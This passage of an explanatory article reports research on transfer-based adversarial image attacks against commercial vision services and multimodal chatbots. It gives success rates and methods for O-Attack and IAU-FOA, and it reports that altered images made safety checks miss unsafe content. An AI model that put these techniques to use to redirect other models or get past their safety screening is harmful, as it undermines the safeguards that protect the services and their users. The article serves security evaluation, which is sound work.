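The averages cover every combination with a ResNet-family surrogate. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the companies by these averages, because the results depend on the categories and thresholds.

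The random patterns used no gradient. The researchers raised or lowered every pixel value at random by a tenth of the brightness range, and tried up to 1,000 patterns per photograph until one fooled the surrogate. These patterns beat the average gradient-based attack on every service. That average includes several algorithms that look for the smallest successful change, and such changes had also transferred poorly between digit networks in 2013. Even so, some of the success against a closed service may come from the size of the change, and not from anything the surrogate has in common with the victim. To test this, a researcher would also have to send random changes of the same size that no surrogate had selected.

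Several laboratory findings did not hold on the services:

- Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates transfer better. On the services, the number of layers in a ResNet surrogate made no clear difference to object classification. In another family, VGG, a 16-layer surrogate raised the error rate by 7.8 percentage points over an 11-layer one, while versions with 13 and 19 layers did not. This is only a partial conflict, because Demontis and colleagues measured simplicity by how much a model's loss varies with its training data, not by counting layers.
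- An earlier study had found that attacks from VGG surrogates transfer to every kind of network, while those from other surrogates seldom leave their own family. Mao and colleagues found no family that did best.
- Targeted attacks had seemed almost never to transfer. On the services, between 2.9% and 10.0% of the images produced the same wrong label as on the surrogate.

The laboratory finding that extra steps don't necessarily help an attack transfer did hold on commercial models. The one-step fast gradient sign method raised the error rate by about 7 points more than PGD, which takes multiple steps. In the laboratory, extra steps on an ordinary surrogate had gained nothing against Mądry and colleagues' robust network.

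### Chatbots that accept images

Recent attacks on closed models have the harder goal of making a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, describe a picture the attacker chose instead of the one it receives. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs for this purpose, changing each pixel value by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. Their surrogates were three versions of CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with captions. Their attack, O-Attack, took about four minutes per image on one consumer graphics card and sent no queries to the victim models while preparing each image.

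The researchers asked the victim model to describe both the altered photograph and the attacker's chosen picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success. Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 mean that the subject is the same but details are missing or the perspective differs. In one example, the original showed a toy fire engine and the chosen picture showed geese on water. Several victims described geese beside a colourful dock or boat, apparently a remnant of the fire engine. A success therefore means that the attacker changed the main subject, but not necessarily that they controlled the whole description. At the strictest thresholds, success rates fell close to zero for many victims.

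| Victim | Success rate of O-Attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.9% |
| Grok (4.3 in the results, 4.1 in the list of models) | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.7% |
| Average | 81.4% |

Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 have public weights, but leaving them out hardly changes the average. For the four closed models, access to the weights could add at most about 19 points on this measure. When Nie and colleagues halved the allowed change to 8 levels, the average for all six victims fell to 47.7%, so access to the weights could add up to 52 points. The advantage may be close to that limit, since earlier work found that attackers with the weights could easily control models that accept images. Nie and colleagues did not measure this advantage, even on the two models with public weights.

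The attack was weaker with fewer surrogates. The average fell from 81.4% with three to 74.9% or 70.3% with two, depending on the pair, and to 60.0% with one. Adding a fourth surrogate to the three raised the average only to 82.2%, in line with the diminishing returns that theory predicts for ensembles.

The choice of algorithm mattered even more. An earlier attack, FOA-Attack, averaged 46.2% with the same three surrogates, less than O-Attack achieved with one. Across a wider set of ten victim models, O-Attack averaged 77.1%, while two other attacks from 2025 averaged 2.1% and 0.6%. A company that tested its model with only those two could have concluded that transfer attacks posed little threat.

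The altered images also got past safety checks. Nie and colleagues asked two models whether images contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably defend against O-Attack in the description task.

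### Checking the results against a second paper

A paper's success rate depends on its images, its judge and the state of each service on the day of the test, so it helps to check it against a second paper. A month after O-Attack, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) published IAU-FOA in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. IAU-FOA has the same goal and budget as O-Attack but uses five surrogates, and its success rate averaged 75.0% on six closed models. Nie and colleagues' main results include three of these models, and both groups ran an older attack, MPCAttack, on those three.

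| Victim | O-Attack (Nie) | IAU-FOA (Jia) | MPCAttack (Nie) | MPCAttack (Jia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 67.2% | 43.5% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.6% | 74.4% | 76.7% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.9% | 78.9% | 77.6% | 67.5% |
| Average | 79.9% | 73.5% | 65.9% | 56.2% |

These figures don't establish whether O-Attack or IAU-FOA, the two new attacks, is better. O-Attack scored 6 points higher, but IAU-FOA probably faced a harder test. MPCAttack, which was included in both tests, scored almost 10 points lower in Jia and colleagues' test of IAU-FOA than in Nie and colleagues' test of O-Attack. IAU-FOA beat MPCAttack by 17 points, and O-Attack beat it by 14.

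The surrogates can't explain the difference in MPCAttack's results, because both groups list the same five. The success threshold can't explain it either. Jia and colleagues count a score of exactly 0.5 as a success and Nie and colleagues don't, which should make Jia and colleagues' later results slightly higher. Other possible explanations include different target pictures, different judges and changes to the services.

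The choice of images alone can change a result by about 10 points. On the same six closed models, IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% with 1,000 pairs of images and 85.5% in a smaller test with 100 pairs. MPCAttack rose by a similar amount, from 58.9% to 69.0%, so the smaller set was evidently easier. A difference of a few points between attacks therefore means little unless they were run on the same test. In both papers, though, an outsider with public surrogates can redirect these models most of the time.

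Jia and colleagues also chose three of the attack's settings by trying several values on the six commercial victim models and keeping the ones that worked best. The finished attack needs no queries, but its design drew on thousands of answers from those models. An attacker with an ordinary account could do the same, unless they had to succeed at the first attempt.

In a later test on five more recent models in August 2026, IAU-FOA's average fell to 66.7%. Settings tuned to the earlier models might explain part of the drop. But MPCAttack's average fell further, from 58.9% to 45.2%, so the newer models were probably harder to attack in general.

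### Shared image encoders

A multimodal model usually has an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a language model that works from those numbers. Many open models use a public encoder such as CLIP. If a closed model did too, an attacker could download that encoder and compute its exact gradients. The attack would then be white-box for the encoder and black-box for the rest of the model.

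Nie and colleagues looked for common structure by comparing how models represent the same 1,000 images. They found similarities between their CLIP surrogates and two open victims, LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL 3.5, against which O-Attack succeeded on 95.5% and 90.4% of images, respectively. But two victims are too few to show that similarity predicts success, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure can't guarantee transfer.

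Nobody outside the companies can repeat the comparison on a closed model, because it requires access to the model's internal activity. High transfer rates could come from a shared encoder, or from encoders that companies trained separately on similar internet pictures, since models trained on similar data tend to rely on the same fragile patterns. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right from success rates alone.

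IAU-FOA averaged 86.3% on six open models, 11 points more than on the six closed ones. The attack used none of the victims' weights in either case, so this gap doesn't measure the benefit of keeping weights secret. The closed models may resemble the surrogates less, or have better protection around them.

### Hidden filters

A commercial service may resize, compress or clean an image before the model receives it. Jia and colleagues tested six such steps in front of the closed models, using the set of 100 image pairs. On average, the steps cut IAU-FOA's success rate from 85.5% to 68.8%. JPEG compression reduced it only to 80.3%, while DISCO, which uses a neural network to remove adversarial changes, reduced it to 58.7%. These figures may overstate the protection, because the researchers did not redesign the attack for each filter, and adaptive attacks have often broken defences that looked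 much stronger.

An outsider usually can't tell which filters a service has. If an attack fails, a filter may have removed the attacker's change to the input, or the change may not have worked on the model anyway. An attacker who had the weights but not the filters would still face part of this problem. Tests on a commercial service therefore measure the security of the whole system, from upload to answer, and a company shouldn't credit all of that security to the model.

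### Model updates

An attacker who has used many queries to adapt an image to one version of a model may have to start again after an update. A pure transfer attack uses nothing from the victim model, so the attacker can send the same image to the new version. The update stops the attack only if it changes how the model interprets the image or adds a filter that blocks it.

Updates can nevertheless make an old attack much weaker. The title of the 2025 paper that introduced M-Attack claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Against GPT-5.4, the same attack succeeded 29.1% of the time in Nie and colleagues' test and 21.9% in Jia and colleagues'. Different ways of counting success may account for some of the drop.

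Newer models are not always harder to attack. IAU-FOA succeeded on 69.6% of images against GPT-5.5 and on 55.7% to 61.4% against three versions of GPT-5.6. Its success rate also fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Updates also make the tests hard to repeat, since a company can change a service without renaming it.

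### Why a capable public model may be a poor surrogate

Outsiders have many public models to choose from. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones in capability by about four months. If surrogates worked better the closer they came to the victim's capability, attackers would have a good surrogate for a new closed model within months of its release.

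Capability tests compare models' answers to ordinary questions, while a transfer attack depends on how those answers change when someone alters the input. Two models can give the same answers but have quite different gradients, as two of Demontis and colleagues' digit classifiers did.

Mao and colleagues found direct evidence of this on commercial services. Surrogates pretrained on a large public collection of photographs were about 5% more accurate than those that weren't. In object classification, attacks built on the pretrained surrogates caused any error 1.8 percentage points less often, but caused the particular error the attacker wanted about 2 points more often. If accuracy made a surrogate resemble the victim, both kinds of attack should have improved.

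A surrogate can also work well without being generally capable. CLIP can't hold a conversation or write a program, but attacks made with three versions of it misled some of the most capable chatbots of early 2026. For an attack through images, the surrogate has to respond to pictures as the victim does, but it doesn't need to be good at mathematics or coding.

An outsider can look up a public model's capability scores, but can't estimate how closely its gradients align with those of a chatbot that returns only text, because the estimate needs numerical scores from the chatbot.
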